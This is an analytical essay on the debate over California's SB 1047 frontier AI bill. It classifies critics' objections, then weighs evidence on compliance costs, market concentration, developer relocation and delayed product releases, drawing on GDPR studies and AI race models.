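OpenAI (2024) made an almost pure jeopardy claim in a letter to Wiener on August 21. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, supported the aim of developing frontier models safely, but wrote that the bill would slow innovation and lead engineers to leave California, and that the federal government should set the rules instead. In one passage about safety, he argued that if states competed with federal agencies for scarce experts, the country would have a weaker and more fragmented defense against threats such as biological weapons. That effect would offset the bill's intended reduction in the same kind of harm.

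Andreessen Horowitz wrote mostly about lost investment, startups' legal costs and the American lead over China. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, was more concerned about universities. In a *Fortune* commentary, Li (2024) argued that programmers would hesitate to build on a model that someone else could switch off, and that students would lose access to models they needed to study. Wiener replied that amendments had limited key requirements to models the developer controlled (Carnegie Endowment, 2024). These would be real harms if they happened, but someone could expect all of them and still think that the bill reduced the risk of a catastrophe.

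Critics gave different reasons for thinking the bill would be futile. Andrew Ng, who founded the Google Brain research team, wrote in *California’s Proposed AI Safety Law Puts Developers at Risk* that it would fail to make AI meaningfully safer because it regulated the technology instead of its applications. He wanted laws against particular uses, such as nonconsensual deepfake pornography. CalChamber said developers could go on building cheaper and more efficient models unchecked, even if those models were dangerous. Andreessen Horowitz argued that the benefits to California were "essentially nil" because federal law already punishes people who make biological weapons or launch large cyberattacks.

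In a joint veto letter, the technology trade association NetChoice (2024) and seven other organizations called the harms that the bill targeted "entirely theoretical". On that view, the bill had almost no harm to prevent. The signers said that California would give something up for protection it didn't need, which combines a futility claim with a jeopardy claim. They did not say that the bill would make AI more dangerous.

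Li also criticized the bill for ignoring bias and deepfakes, and said that it failed to address the issues "it was authored to solve". But Wiener had not written it to solve those issues, and he told Goldman (2024), in *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate*, that other bills covered deepfakes and discrimination. A law isn't futile just because it leaves other problems alone, so Li's complaint makes more sense as a claim about priorities. Ng did claim that the bill was futile, because he said it would fail at its own purpose.

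### Lofgren's two letters

Zoe Lofgren of San Jose was the senior Democrat on the US House science committee. Her letters show how hard it can be to give a text a single label.

In her August 7 letter to Wiener, published by the House Science Committee Democrats (2024), Lofgren wrote that the bill would create "unnecessary risks for both the public and California's economy". Most of the reasons she gave are not perversity claims, although that statement sounds like one. She thought the science of testing models was too immature for the bill to achieve its goals, which is a futility claim. She expected companies to stop releasing open models because they could be liable for other people's misuse. She also warned that companies might incorporate elsewhere or withhold models from California, but she did not explain how either response would put the public at greater risk. Near the end she wrote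 that the bill would not be good even for protection against possible harm, which could mean either that it would do nothing or that it would make things worse.

Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) wrote to the speaker of the State Assembly, Robert Rivas, on August 19, after Wiener had announced his main amendments. Anna Eshoo was another California Democrat in the House. They welcomed the changes but still opposed the bill, and this letter contains almost every objection in the debate:

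- Someone in another state could release the same open models, and Californians could download them, so the bill would do little to stop anyone from building a weapon (futility).
- Developers would have an incentive to keep their most capable models closed, although openness was "critical to the transparency and safety of these systems" (close to perversity).
- The largest companies would entrench their dominance, partly by influencing the regulator.
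- Open-source development would move to another jurisdiction.
- California's innovation economy would suffer, and the United States could lose its lead over China (jeopardy).

The claims about large companies and relocation have no label in this list because they could belong to more than one type.

The table classifies the main texts by what their authors asserted. All the dates are in 2024.

| Author | Date | Claim | Mechanism | Type |
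|---|---|---|---|---|
| Howard | April 29 | AI could become less safe | Less outside scrutiny; control by a few companies | Perversity, jeopardy |
| R Street and others | June | Safety research could suffer | Gradual end of open models near the frontier | Offset, jeopardy |
| Howard | June 17 | The bill would cover almost no large models, or would block all open ones | Ambiguous definition of an AI model | Futility or perversity, depending on the reading |
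| Ng | Before the August amendments | AI would be no safer | Regulates technology, not uses | Futility, jeopardy |
| Andreessen Horowitz | August 2 | Innovation would suffer for almost no benefit | Legal costs; existing laws already apply; kill switches | Jeopardy, futility, offset |
| Li | August 6 | Academia and small companies would suffer | Liability and kill switches | Jeopardy, with a complaint about priorities |
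| Lofgren | August 7 | Needless risks to the public and the economy | Immature science; fewer open models | Futility, jeopardy; perversity hinted at |
| Mozilla, EleutherAI, and Hugging Face | August 8 | The open-source community would suffer | Vague duties that open developers can't meet | Jeopardy |
| Lofgren and Eshoo | August 19 | Little protection, less openness | Release in other states; shift to closed models | Futility, jeopardy, close to perversity |
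| OpenAI | August 21 | Innovation would slow | Patchwork of state rules; engineers leave | Jeopardy, offset |
| CalChamber | August 23 | California could be more vulnerable | Weaker defenses against models built elsewhere | Perversity, futility, jeopardy |
| NetChoice and others | August | Real costs, theoretical harms | Compliance costs and uncertainty | Futility, jeopardy |
| Mozilla | Late August | AI would become less safe | Consolidation; harm to open source | Perversity, jeopardy |
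| Chilson, in the *Open Letter* | September | Safety would suffer | Developers copy one another to avoid liability | Perversity |
| Newsom | September 29 | False sense of security | Small dangerous models escape the rules | Futility, close to perversity |

### Objections that pull against each other

Howard's two texts look inconsistent at first. In April he warned that the bill would stifle open-source AI. In June he argued in *What policy makers need to know about AI* (Howard, 2024) that the bill as written would cover hardly any large models.

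Howard's June argument depends on the bill's definition of an AI model, which at that time referred to outputs that "can influence physical or virtual environments". A base model, a language model that has only learned to predict missing words, doesn't influence anything until someone builds it into a product. Howard said that, read narrowly, the definition therefore excluded base models. The bill would then not cover products built on them either, because adapting a base model takes little computing compared with training it, which would make the bill futile.

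Howard thought the bill, read broadly, would block every open model above the threshold. Developers would have to show that a model was safe before releasing it, but anyone who downloads a model can change its behavior. His example was Qwen 2, a Chinese model that repeated the Chinese government's positions on Taiwan and Xinjiang. Other developers reversed those answers with about 0.03 percent of the original training time. No developer could rule out every such change, so none could show that an open model was safe. He thought researchers would lose the chance to study the most capable models, open development would leave California, and Americans would come to rely on Chinese models.

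Howard was therefore saying that one of two things would happen, which is not a contradiction. He later added a note that a state legislative committee had told him the wording was a mistake and the bill was meant to regulate systems, not models. The second half of his argument is also too strong, because the bill never required proof of safety. Even the "reasonable assurance" required in the June version did not mean certainty.

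More often, the same tension is about timing. Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models* reported that Meta used 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train the largest Llama 3.1 model, less than half the bill's threshold. Supporters and opponents could both be telling the truth, because the bill would leave that model alone but later ones would cross the threshold. The R Street coalition acknowledged that the bill would not ban any existing open model, but predicted that open models near the frontier would gradually be phased out.

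The bill could also have affected many people while covering almost nobody, because other companies rely on models from the developers it covered. Under the final text, a startup that cheaply adapted an open model would have had none of a developer's duties. A company training a billion-dollar model would have had all of them, and might have decided not to publish the weights. The startup would then have lost a model it wanted to use, even though the bill did not regulate it.

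The second tension is within Lofgren and Eshoo's letter. If developers elsewhere release the same models, safety researchers can download them as easily as terrorists can. Leakage is the share of an activity reduced in a regulated place that reappears in a less regulated one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the bill led California companies to withhold ten open models and that developers elsewhere released eight equivalent ones. Leakage would be 80 percent, and the world would have only two fewer open models. The misuse prevented and the research lost would each be about a fifth of what they would be without leakage. With complete leakage, the amount of misuse and research would not change. Leakage affects the size of the result but not whether it is good or bad, unless the developers who fill the gap are less careful.

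It is also hard to argue both that the dangers are imaginary and that the bill would increase them. R Street published the June letter about losses to safety research, and in August it signed the letter that called the harms the bill was meant to prevent entirely theoretical. If catastrophic harms are only theoretical, losing research into them matters little. The two letters are consistent only if the research mainly protects people from more ordinary harms. In that case, the objection about lost research is a jeopardy claim and doesn't show that the bill would defeat its purpose.

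Finally, some critics said that the bill would help the largest companies, yet some of those companies opposed it. OpenAI wanted federal rules instead. Meta's deputy chief privacy officer complained to Wiener of "unrealistic obligations on open source providers", according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*. The critics could still be right, because a rule can cost a large company money but cost its smaller rivals proportionally more. The large company would then gain market share and still prefer to have no rule. This prediction and the prediction that companies will leave could both be true if small companies move away and large ones pay lawyers and stay.

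### From side effects to a backfire

Many opponents assumed that the bill would backfire if it strengthened incumbents or drove companies away. Suppose three companies ended up with 90 percent of the frontier model market instead of 70 percent. Prices might rise and startups might fail, but AI would be more dangerous only if concentration led to worse safeguards or made each failure more damaging. Concentration could also make AI safer, since three companies may be easier to supervise than ten and may feel less pressure to rush.

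The argument that companies would leave California also needs an extra step to show that the bill would backfire. Jeffrey Quesnelle, founder of the AI startup Nous Research, wrote in his message to Newsom that the company had begun moving its offices out of California because of the bill. The state would lose some tax revenue and jobs, but a company that does the same work in Texas with the same safeguards is no more dangerous than before. The bill would backfire only if companies became less careful after moving, or if more careful companies fell behind less careful ones abroad.

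The opponents' texts contain four predictions that evidence can test, and each needs a further step to become a perversity claim:

1. The largest AI companies would become stronger, because they can afford lawyers and auditors more easily than their rivals can, or because they would influence the regulator. The bill is perverse only if concentrated control makes AI more dangerous by more than the bill's safeguards make it safer.
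2. Developers would move out of California or the United States. The bill is perverse only if the move adds more danger than the rules remove among the developers who stay.
3. Companies would release fewer open-weight models, and safety research would suffer. The bill is perverse only if the lost research and scrutiny would have prevented more harm than people would have caused by misusing those models, and if the difference exceeds the bill's other benefits.
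4. Developers would become less careful, because they would copy one another's practices to avoid liability, or because the public would feel protected and stop pressing them. This would add to the danger directly, so the remaining question is whether it would add more than the bill's tests, audits and safeguards took away.

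## Would the rules have strengthened the largest AI companies?

The claim that SB 1047 would have strengthened the largest AI companies depends mainly on fixed costs, which are about the same for companies of any size. A developer would have had to write a safety protocol, hire an auditor and pay lawyers to read the statute whether it spent $100 million or $10 billion on training. Those costs would have been a smaller share of the larger developer's spending and sales.

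Suppose, for illustration, that each covered developer trains one model a year and spends $5 million a year complying with the bill.

| Cost of the training run | Compliance cost | Share of training cost |
|---|---|---|
| $50 million (below the threshold) | $0 | 0% |
| Just over $100 million | $5 million | 5% |
| $1 billion | $5 million | 0.5% |
| $10 billion | $5 million | 0.05% |

Compliance costs would take up ten times as large a share of the budget for a developer just above the threshold as for one spending $1 billion. A developer spending $50 million would be exempt and pay nothing, which would give it a slight advantage over every covered competitor. The exemption therefore leaves mid-sized companies, rather than the smallest ones, most at risk.

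Only the fixed part of the compliance cost favors large developers. Nathan Calvin, who helped to draft the bill, told the 80,000 Hours podcast in August 2024 that compliance would probably cost a single-digit percentage of the cost of training. If it cost every developer exactly 3 percent, one that spent $100 million on training would pay $3 million, one that spent $1 billion would pay $30 million, and neither would gain an advantage. Some duties probably do grow with the model, since a more capable model needs more tests and is more attractive to thieves. If compliance cost $2 million plus 3 percent of training, the burden would be 5 percent on a $100 million run and 3.2 percent on a $1 billion run, a much smaller gap than in the table.

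The largest companies also had a head start. Calvin argued that AI companies could afford to comply because the bill wrote into law what they had already promised voluntarily. But critics can use the same fact, because a company that already had a safety team and a testing program would have had little to add, while a new competitor would have had to build both.

### How much would compliance have cost?

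The available estimates of compliance costs are rough, and most concern laws other than SB 1047. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025), a study of how companies might get around the EU's AI Act, cites estimates that compliance could cost as much as €400,000 for some AI systems, or add as much as 17 percent to development costs. If both figures described the same project, it would have cost about €2.4 million to build. The same €400,000 would be 0.4 percent of the cost of a €100 million training run.

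AEI's *Why New York’s New AI Legislation Is Problematic* estimates that the state's RAISE Act would require 1,070 to 2,810 hours of work in the first year, or roughly one full-time employee. At an assumed $200 an hour, that would cost $214,000 to $562,000. The author, who is critical of the law, got the figures by asking language models to read it and estimate the hours.

That is a weak method, but official estimates may be no better. AEI's *How Much Might AI Legislation Cost in the US* calls compliance estimates "notoriously unreliable" and compares some of them. For a California rule on risk assessments, the official estimate was 120 hours in the first year. Two language models estimated 400 to 580 hours, and a third estimated 90 to 250. Even if the highest RAISE estimate were too low by a factor of five, the cost at $200 an hour would be $2.8 million.

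SB 1047 would have cost developers more than a disclosure law, because its most expensive duties went beyond paperwork. Developers would have had to protect their models against sophisticated attackers, pay for yearly audits, and perhaps delay releases to improve safeguards. Assuming a cost of $5 million a year is therefore not excessive, and the true figure could be higher. But it would have to be several times higher to make up a large part of the budget of a company that can spend $100 million on one training run.

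### Which smaller companies could have lost out?

The fixed cost would have been hardest on a company about to cross the threshold. It would have had to produce its first protocol, audit and signed statement of compliance at about the same time, possibly before it had much revenue. Andreessen Horowitz argued that large software companies have "armies of lawyers", while startups spend most of their money on computing and have to hire expensive outside counsel.

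Garrison Lovely, a journalist writing for The Nation, found this hard to take seriously in *California's AI Safety Bill Is a Mask-Off Moment for the Industry* (2024). He asked how startups could be rich enough to train models of unprecedented cost but too poor to carry out basic safety practices. He is right that they could afford those practices, but a cost that a company can afford can still put it at a disadvantage if its larger rivals barely notice the same cost.

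Most startups never train a model that large, so their risk was indirect. *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill* (Bloomberg Law, 2024) reports that many build their products on open-weight models because they can't afford to train their own. If companies such as Meta had limited their liability by no longer publishing weights, those startups would have had to rent access to closed models from a few large developers. Fei-Fei Li told Bloomberg Law that the bill "might protect the Big Tech".

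Calvin rightly thought this objection was fairer than the one about compliance costs. It applies even if no startup crosses the threshold, so exempting startups doesn't address it.

SB 1047 would have given startups some protection from large developers' legal risk. It would have voided any contract that shifted a developer's liability under the bill to a customer in exchange for access, according to AGORA's unofficial copy of the final text, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024). Large developers could still have raised their prices.

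Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, argued that the bill discriminated against startups by treating frontier models more strictly than the derivative models that it said large companies favor. This seems backwards, because the largest companies train frontier models, while startups more often adapt others' models.

### Would startups have crossed the threshold?

Supporters mainly replied that the bill exempted startups. Calvin said Wiener had added the $100 million cost test partly in response to worries about competition. No existing model met both tests in August 2024, according to the podcast's host.

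Opponents answered that the exemption would not last. Andreessen Horowitz told Wiener on August 2 that at least three models already exceeded a threshold in the bill, 3 × 10^25 operations, that none had done so 16 months earlier, and that the number of models covered would probably at least triple within a year. But that threshold applied only to fine-tuning a model that was already covered. The firm had counted models trained from scratch, such as Gemini 1.0 Ultra and the largest Llama 3.1, for which the threshold was 10^26 operations.

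The firm also said that even early-stage startups routinely have training costs above $100 million, and pointed to startups that had raised more than that from investors. But the bill counted only the market price of the computing used to train a model, not money raised or spending on salaries and data. *To Help AI Startups Compete, Use Revenue-based Thresholds* (Appenzeller and Perault, 2025), by two Andreessen Horowitz authors, estimates that as much as 90 percent of the true cost of developing a model comes before the final training run. On that estimate, a company whose final run cost $100 million could have spent $1 billion in all, and few companies with that much to spend are small.

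Under the final text, cheaper computing and more efficient algorithms would have taken models out of the bill. A model was covered only if it met both the compute test and the cost test. Cheaper computing would have brought some models below the cost threshold, and a more efficient model that needed fewer than 10^26 operations would have failed the compute test. Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) argued the opposite in *SB 1047 What You Need to Know With Anjney Midha*, claiming that these trends would make the threshold "quickly expand to cover many more models".

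*Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* criticizes the bill for this. The article cites a projection by the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, that the cost of 10^26 operations would fall from about $155 million in 2024 to $31 million in 2029. At the 2029 price, $100 million would buy about 3.2 × 10^26 operations, so a developer could train a model with three times the nominal threshold's number of operations and remain exempt. The article also mentions a report that Anthropic trained Claude 3.7 with just under 10^26 operations for a few tens of millions of dollars. If the report is correct, the bill would not have covered a leading company's flagship model in early 2025.

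Later rule changes could have drawn in only a few more companies. The Government Operations Agency could have lowered the threshold of 10^26 operations, but lowering the $100 million cost threshold would have required the legislature to pass another law. At the projected 2024 price, $100 million bought about 6.5 × 10^25 operations, so a lower operations threshold could have added models costing between $100 million and $155 million. Once 10^26 operations cost less than $100 million, lowering that threshold would have added no models, because any model using fewer operations would have cost too little to be covered.

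A better argument for opponents was that spending on frontier models was rising. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) gives estimates of $2.1 million for training GPT-3 and $41 million for GPT-4. It also quotes a prediction by Anthropic's chief executive that frontier models would cost about $1 billion to train in 2024 and $10 billion a generation later. If competing at the frontier costs that much, every serious new competitor will eventually cross the $100 million line. But for a company spending $1 billion or more on training, a compliance cost of $5 million would be at most half a percent of the training budget. The companies with most reason to worry were those planning to spend a few hundred million dollars and compete just behind the leaders.

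Later laws have mostly removed this problem by basing their thresholds on revenue. Appenzeller and Perault had asked for revenue thresholds in May 2025, because a company with large sales can pay for lawyers and auditors. They had much higher figures in mind than the $500 million California adopted in SB 53, and cited a Texas proposal of $100 billion as one that would still separate large companies from small ones. California legislators had raised the SB 53 threshold from $100 million to meet opponents' concerns, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. New York later replaced its compute-based definition of a large developer with the same revenue test, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*.

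A startup with billions of dollars from investors but few sales therefore avoids most of SB 53's duties. No agency can change that on its own. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) explains that the California Department of Technology only sends the legislature recommended updates each year.

This also makes new companies' success since SB 53 a poor test of the claim about SB 1047. A law that requires little of new companies should not deter many of them, so seeing many new companies would not show that SB 1047 would have been harmless. SB 53 is also narrower, with lighter duties, as Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* notes. The number of new companies is small, too. If six companies a year normally raised enough money to train a frontier model and only five did so in 2026, the difference could easily be due to chance or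 higher chip prices.

*The Evidence Gap* (Ramaswamy and Perault, 2026), written by lawyers at Andreessen Horowitz, argues that judges who must weigh the costs of state AI laws against their benefits almost never have the data to do it well. It still predicts that a patchwork of state laws will make it harder for startups to compete, although supporting that prediction would require the same missing data.

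### What happened after Europe's privacy law?

Economists have better data on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU privacy law that regulators began to enforce on May 25, 2018. Critics had warned that it would favor large technology companies.

Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022), in *Privacy & market concentration*, tested this by visiting more than 27,000 leading websites throughout 2018 through a connection that made them appear to be in France. They recorded which outside companies, or vendors, each site used for services such as advertising and audience measurement. A week after enforcement began, the number of links between sites and vendors had fallen by 15 percent. Sites were more likely to keep the largest vendors, so concentration rose by 17 percent, mostly to the benefit of Google and Facebook.

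By the end of 2018, both changes had disappeared in the market as a whole, but they lasted longer in advertising, the category that regulators had examined most closely. Sites' use of advertising vendors fell by 24 percent at first and was still down 6 percent at the end of the year. Concentration in advertising rose by 25.3 percent at first and was still up 6.3 percent at the end of the year.

The recovery doesn't prove that the effect was temporary. The use of vendors had been growing for years, so even after returning to its old level, it could still have been lower than it would have been without the law. Regulators also issued no fines in this industry until the end of 2020, so websites may have concluded that they could ignore the rules. *European Privacy Law and Global Markets for Data*, by Batikas, Bechtold and colleagues, followed more than 110,000 websites for 18 months and also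 found that concentration increased, with most vendors losing market share.

In both studies, the change came from the vendors' customers. The GDPR made websites responsible for the data they shared, and Johnson and colleagues suggest that large vendors may have looked safer to them. SB 1047 would have put its duties on model developers, not on the businesses that used their models, so those businesses would have had less reason to switch to the largest developers.

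*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) is more relevant to new competitors. It tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from July 2016 to October 2019. About a third of available apps disappeared when the GDPR took effect, and the rate of new app releases fell by 47.2 percent. The researchers also surveyed 650 German developers. One in seven had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already developed.

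Some of the lost apps would have been successful. The number of new apps that became successful fell by more than 40 percent, according to NBER's *Impacts of the European Union's Data Protection Regulations*. Janßen and colleagues explain this with a simple model in which developers launch an app if they expect it to earn more than it costs to make. Developers can't predict success well, so higher costs also stop some apps that looked marginal but would have become hits. The researchers estimate that the long-run loss to consumers is about a third of the value they got from apps.

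These numbers are less certain than they look. The GDPR applied to any company with European users, so the researchers had few unaffected apps for comparison and relied largely on changes over time. Apps also became less intrusive, as the law intended, though this trend had already begun.

The same economic model may explain why SB 1047 would have deterred far fewer companies. Suppose an app costs €2,000 to make and a law adds €1,000. The law stops every app expected to earn between €2,000 and €3,000, which could be a large share of small apps. If an AI model costs $100 million to train and a law adds $5 million, the law stops only projects expected to earn between $100 million and $105 million.

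A law's effect on competition depends as much on which companies it covers as on what compliance costs them. The GDPR applied to millions of small businesses, so it could drive many of them out and leave the largest companies with more of the market. SB 1047 would have covered only a handful of developers, including the largest companies. However, there are so few companies at the frontier that losing even one could matter, and nobody can tell in advance which new company would have become important. The GDPR studies therefore support the general claim that regulation can strengthen the largest companies, but they can't be used to predict that SB 1047 would have had an effect of similar size.

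### Why did the large companies oppose the bill?

According to Lovely, no major AI company supported SB 1047 in mid-August 2024. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed it. A Microsoft lobbyist told him that the company was officially neutral but preferred a national law. Anthropic offered to support the bill if legislators made extensive changes, and Calvin described its position before that offer as neutral.

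The large companies' opposition to the bill is good evidence that they weren't using it to keep rivals out, but weaker evidence about how it would have affected those rivals. Suppose the bill would cost a large company $20 million a year in compliance and legal risk, but earn it $12 million in extra profit because a smaller rival would give up. The company would lose $8 million overall and oppose the bill, even though the market would become more concentrated.

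Calvin thought many opponents feared that SB 1047 would be the first of a series of state laws regulating models. If the largest companies shared that fear, they might have opposed even a bill that gave them a small advantage over their rivals. Calvin was also skeptical of companies that say they welcome regulation. He said they often want the government to impose their current practices on everyone else and let them certify their own compliance. SB 1047 did not offer them this, because it required outside audits.

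Andreessen Horowitz's opposition may be less informative than its many startup investments suggest, because, as Lovely points out, it had also invested in OpenAI and Facebook. Startups did not all agree with the firm either, since Calvin named two AI startups, Imbue and Notion, among the bill's supporters.

Lofgren and Eshoo warned that the largest companies would influence the regulator. The final text would have created a nine-member Board of Frontier Models to approve the agency's rules and guidance, with one seat for the AI industry and one for the open-source community. Members could not have had a financial interest in a company that the board regulated. Large companies could still have had influence without lobbying, because a new competitor might have had to match any expensive practices they adopted to persuade a court that it had taken reasonable care.

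### Is a concentrated industry more dangerous?

There are good arguments both for and against the view that having fewer companies at the frontier makes catastrophes more likely.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor criticize licensing and other policies that try to limit who can have powerful AI. They argue that society becomes fragile when only a few companies supply such AI, because many products then depend on the same models and share their weaknesses. They would rather make society resilient, so that no single failure is catastrophic.

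Suppose one company supplies the AI that every power grid uses, and has a 2 percent chance each year of a serious failure. Each year there is a 2 percent chance that every grid has trouble at once. If ten companies with the same risk each supply a tenth of the grids, and their failures are independent, there is an 18 percent chance that at least one fails, but almost no chance that all ten do. The average damage is the same in both cases, but the first should matter more for a bill about catastrophes.

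Having more AI companies can increase the risk of misuse. Someone who wants help making a biological weapon needs only one capable model with weak safeguards. If each company has a 2 percent chance of releasing such a model, the chance that at least one is available is 2 percent with one company and 18 percent with ten.

Competition can also make each company less careful. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modeled this in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). Each team in their model chooses a level of precaution from 0 (none) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus precaution wins the race. The chance that the winner's AI is safe equals the winner's level of precaution.

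Suppose the teams know each other's capabilities and each cares only about winning safely itself. If the leader's capability is 0.8 and its closest rival's is 0.5, the rival can score 0.5 by taking no precautions. To stay ahead, the leader has to keep its own precautions to about 0.3, which leaves a 70 percent chance of disaster. More teams usually mean a smaller lead. If capabilities are spread randomly and evenly between 0 and 1, the average lead with *n* teams is 1/(*n* + 1), so the average chance of disaster rises from 67 percent with two teams to 83 percent with five.

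These figures come from a model in which one team wins everything and safety work always slows a team down, so they are not forecasts. But Alex Bores, the New York legislator behind the RAISE Act, describes the same pressure in *The RAISE Act can stop the AI industry’s race to the bottom*. He writes that companies whose competitors skip safety steps are pushed to do the same.

Bores's remedy is a minimum standard for everyone. The original model doesn't include one, but it is easy to add. Suppose a law requires precautions of at least 0.5 and the two teams' capabilities are unchanged.

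| Who must meet the minimum | Winner | Winner's precautions | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Leader | 0.3 | 70% |
| Both teams | Leader | 0.8 | 20% |
| Only the leader | Rival | 0.2 | 80% |

When the law covers both teams, the rival can't win by abandoning safety, so the leader can be more careful than the law requires and still win. When it covers only the leader, the leader's score falls to 0.3 and the rival can win with precautions of just 0.2, which makes a disaster more likely than it would be with no law.

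In this model, whom the law covers can matter more than how many companies there are. Going from two teams to five raised the average risk by 17 percentage points, while extending the minimum from the leader to both teams lowered it by 60 points. SB 1047's compliance costs would probably have changed the number of frontier companies very little, so its effect on safety through concentration would probably have been small in either direction. A capable rival outside the law would have been a greater danger. The exemption for startups could have left such a rival uncovered if a company had found a way to match the leaders for less than $100 million.

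## Would AI development have moved out of California or the United States?

Rivals beyond the law's reach could include foreign companies and companies that had left California. OpenAI told Wiener in August 2024 that SB 1047 would lead California's engineers and entrepreneurs to leave the state. Fortune (2024) reported that Wiener called the claim that companies would leave a "tired argument". PYMNTS's *California Senator Responds to OpenAI Opposition to AI Bill* reports that he said leaving would make no sense because the bill applied to any company doing business in California.

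OpenAI's letter also endorsed Lofgren's warning that companies might incorporate elsewhere or not release models in California. Wiener's reply addressed companies that might move to avoid the bill, but not engineers who might leave or models that companies might withhold. People in the wider debate conflated four events that have different causes and different effects on safety.

| Event | Would it have avoided SB 1047? | When would it make AI more dangerous? |
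|---|---|---|
| A company moves its headquarters | No, if it still did business in California | If the company became less careful after moving |
| A company moves its researchers or its training runs | No, if it still did business in California | If the new site were less secure or had less safety expertise |
| A company withholds a product from Californians | Only if it gave up its other business in the state too | If people switched to less safe products |
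| Foreign developers gain ground | Often, because California could rarely enforce the bill against them | If they were less careful than the developers they displaced |

### Why moving away would not have been enough

A company that moved from San Francisco to Austin but kept selling to Californians would still have needed the same safety protocol, audits and incident reports. States already regulate some products that are made elsewhere but sold within their borders. In 2023 the US Supreme Court let California keep a ban on selling pork from pigs raised in very small pens, even though most of the farms affected were in other states.

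A company that trained a model in Texas and had no customers, staff or property in California could still have argued, with a good chance of success, that the state had no authority over it. To avoid the bill, a developer would have had to give up the California market as well as its offices there. Suppose a company sells $10 billion a year, a tenth of it in California, at a 10 percent profit. Withdrawing would cost it $100 million a year in profit. If compliance cost $5 million a year, as in the earlier example, the company would have to expect more than $95 million a year in added costs from legal risk or delay for leaving to pay off.

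Engineers and founders can leave for reasons other than avoiding the bill. They may dislike being regulated, or see the first law as a sign of worse to come. Nous Research, the startup that told Newsom it had begun moving its offices, may have thought this way. But OpenAI wrote of people seeking "greater opportunity elsewhere", and the bill gave engineers little reason to expect more freedom at a large developer in another state, which would have had the same duties if it sold to Californians.

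*Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* reports some critics' view that the bill's "broad extraterritorial reach" could help to slow development or push it offshore. Broad reach makes a law more burdensome, but it also gives companies less reason to move, so it is more likely to make them withhold products than relocate.

### How much development would have to move?

Even if companies left and escaped the rules, the law would not necessarily have backfired. Suppose California's developers carry out 100 projects a year, each with a risk of 10 on some scale, for a total of 1,000. A new rule cuts the risk to 8 for each project that stays, but projects that move carry a risk of 12, perhaps because the companies leave experienced safety staff behind or because nobody supervises them there.

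| Share of projects that moves | Total risk if moved projects carry 12 | Total risk if moved projects carry 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 800 | 800 |
| 25% | 900 | 850 |
| 50% | 1,000 | 900 |
| 75% | 1,100 | 950 |
| 100% | 1,200 | 1,000 |

With a destination risk of 12, the rule is perverse only if more than half of the projects move. With a destination risk of 10, even complete relocation only restores the starting level, which would make the rule futile but not perverse. The break-even share is:

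**(risk before the rule − risk of projects that stay) ÷ (risk of projects that move − risk of projects that stay)**

In the first case, the break-even share is (10 − 8) ÷ (12 − 8), or 50 percent. A weaker rule would backfire at a lower share. If it cut the risk only from 10 to 9.5, the break-even share would be 0.5 ÷ 2.5, or 20 percent, although a rule that requires so little would also give companies less reason to leave.

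The table is based on leakage of 100 percent, meaning that every project that leaves California continues somewhere else. If companies cancelled a fifth of the departing projects, leakage would be 80 percent. If all 100 projects left, 80 would continue elsewhere with a risk of 12 each, for a total of 960, slightly less than at the start. If Wiener was right that the bill would still apply to companies that moved, the moved projects would each carry a risk of about 8 and the total would hardly change.

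Economists have estimated leakage most often for climate policy, where a carbon price in one country can push steel or cement production into another. Frédéric Branger and Philippe Quirion (2014), in *Would Border Carbon Adjustments Prevent Carbon Leakage and Heavy Industry Competitiveness Losses?*, combined 25 studies, whose estimates typically ran from 5 to 25 percent and averaged 14 percent. At the average rate, a country that cuts its emissions by 100 tons raises emissions abroad by 14 tons, so global emissions still fall by 86 tons.

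A carbon price raises total emissions only if leakage exceeds 100 percent. Mustafa Babiker's *Climate Change Policy, Market Structure, and Carbon Leakage* (2005) reported leakage as high as 130 percent in a model in which energy-intensive industries relocate easily. That estimate is an outlier, but the model's assumptions may fit AI developers better than cement makers, since a research team can relocate much faster than a cement plant. But Branger and Quirion's average leakage estimate fell to 6 percent in simulations where importers also had to pay for carbon. SB 1047 would have worked a little like a carbon charge on imports, because outside companies selling in California would have had the same duties as local ones.

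### Products that reached Europe late

There is better evidence about companies withholding products than about companies relocating. Fortune (2025) listed OpenAI's video generator Sora, Google's Gemini and Meta's AI assistant among the products that had been slow to reach Europe. Euronews (2025) put the typical delay for major technology products at three to five months and named regulation as one of the main causes.

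GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* covers 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026, including those that weren't delayed. The companies delayed or withheld 11 percent of releases in the EU and 7 percent in the UK, relative to the United States. Meta did so most often, delaying or withholding about 26 percent of its releases in the EU.

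GovAI tentatively attributes 56 of the 68 delays and non-releases mainly to regulation, especially data protection law, which restricts training on personal data. It found no strong evidence that the EU's AI Act had caused any of them. This is only weak evidence that safety rules don't delay releases, because the Act's provisions on general-purpose models had been in force for only ten months of the period and regulators could not yet enforce them.

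The delays rarely kept Europeans from the best model available at the time. The UK never had to wait for the model that ranked highest on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a measure that combines many benchmarks. The EU waited once, for 71 days, for the web version of Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, though software developers there could use the model from the start. In the first five months of 2026, the companies did not delay or withhold any publicly released model in either market. Vera Jourová, then an EU commissioner, thought some delay acceptable. CEPA, a think tank, quotes her as saying that new technology might come "one, two months, half a year later than somewhere else".

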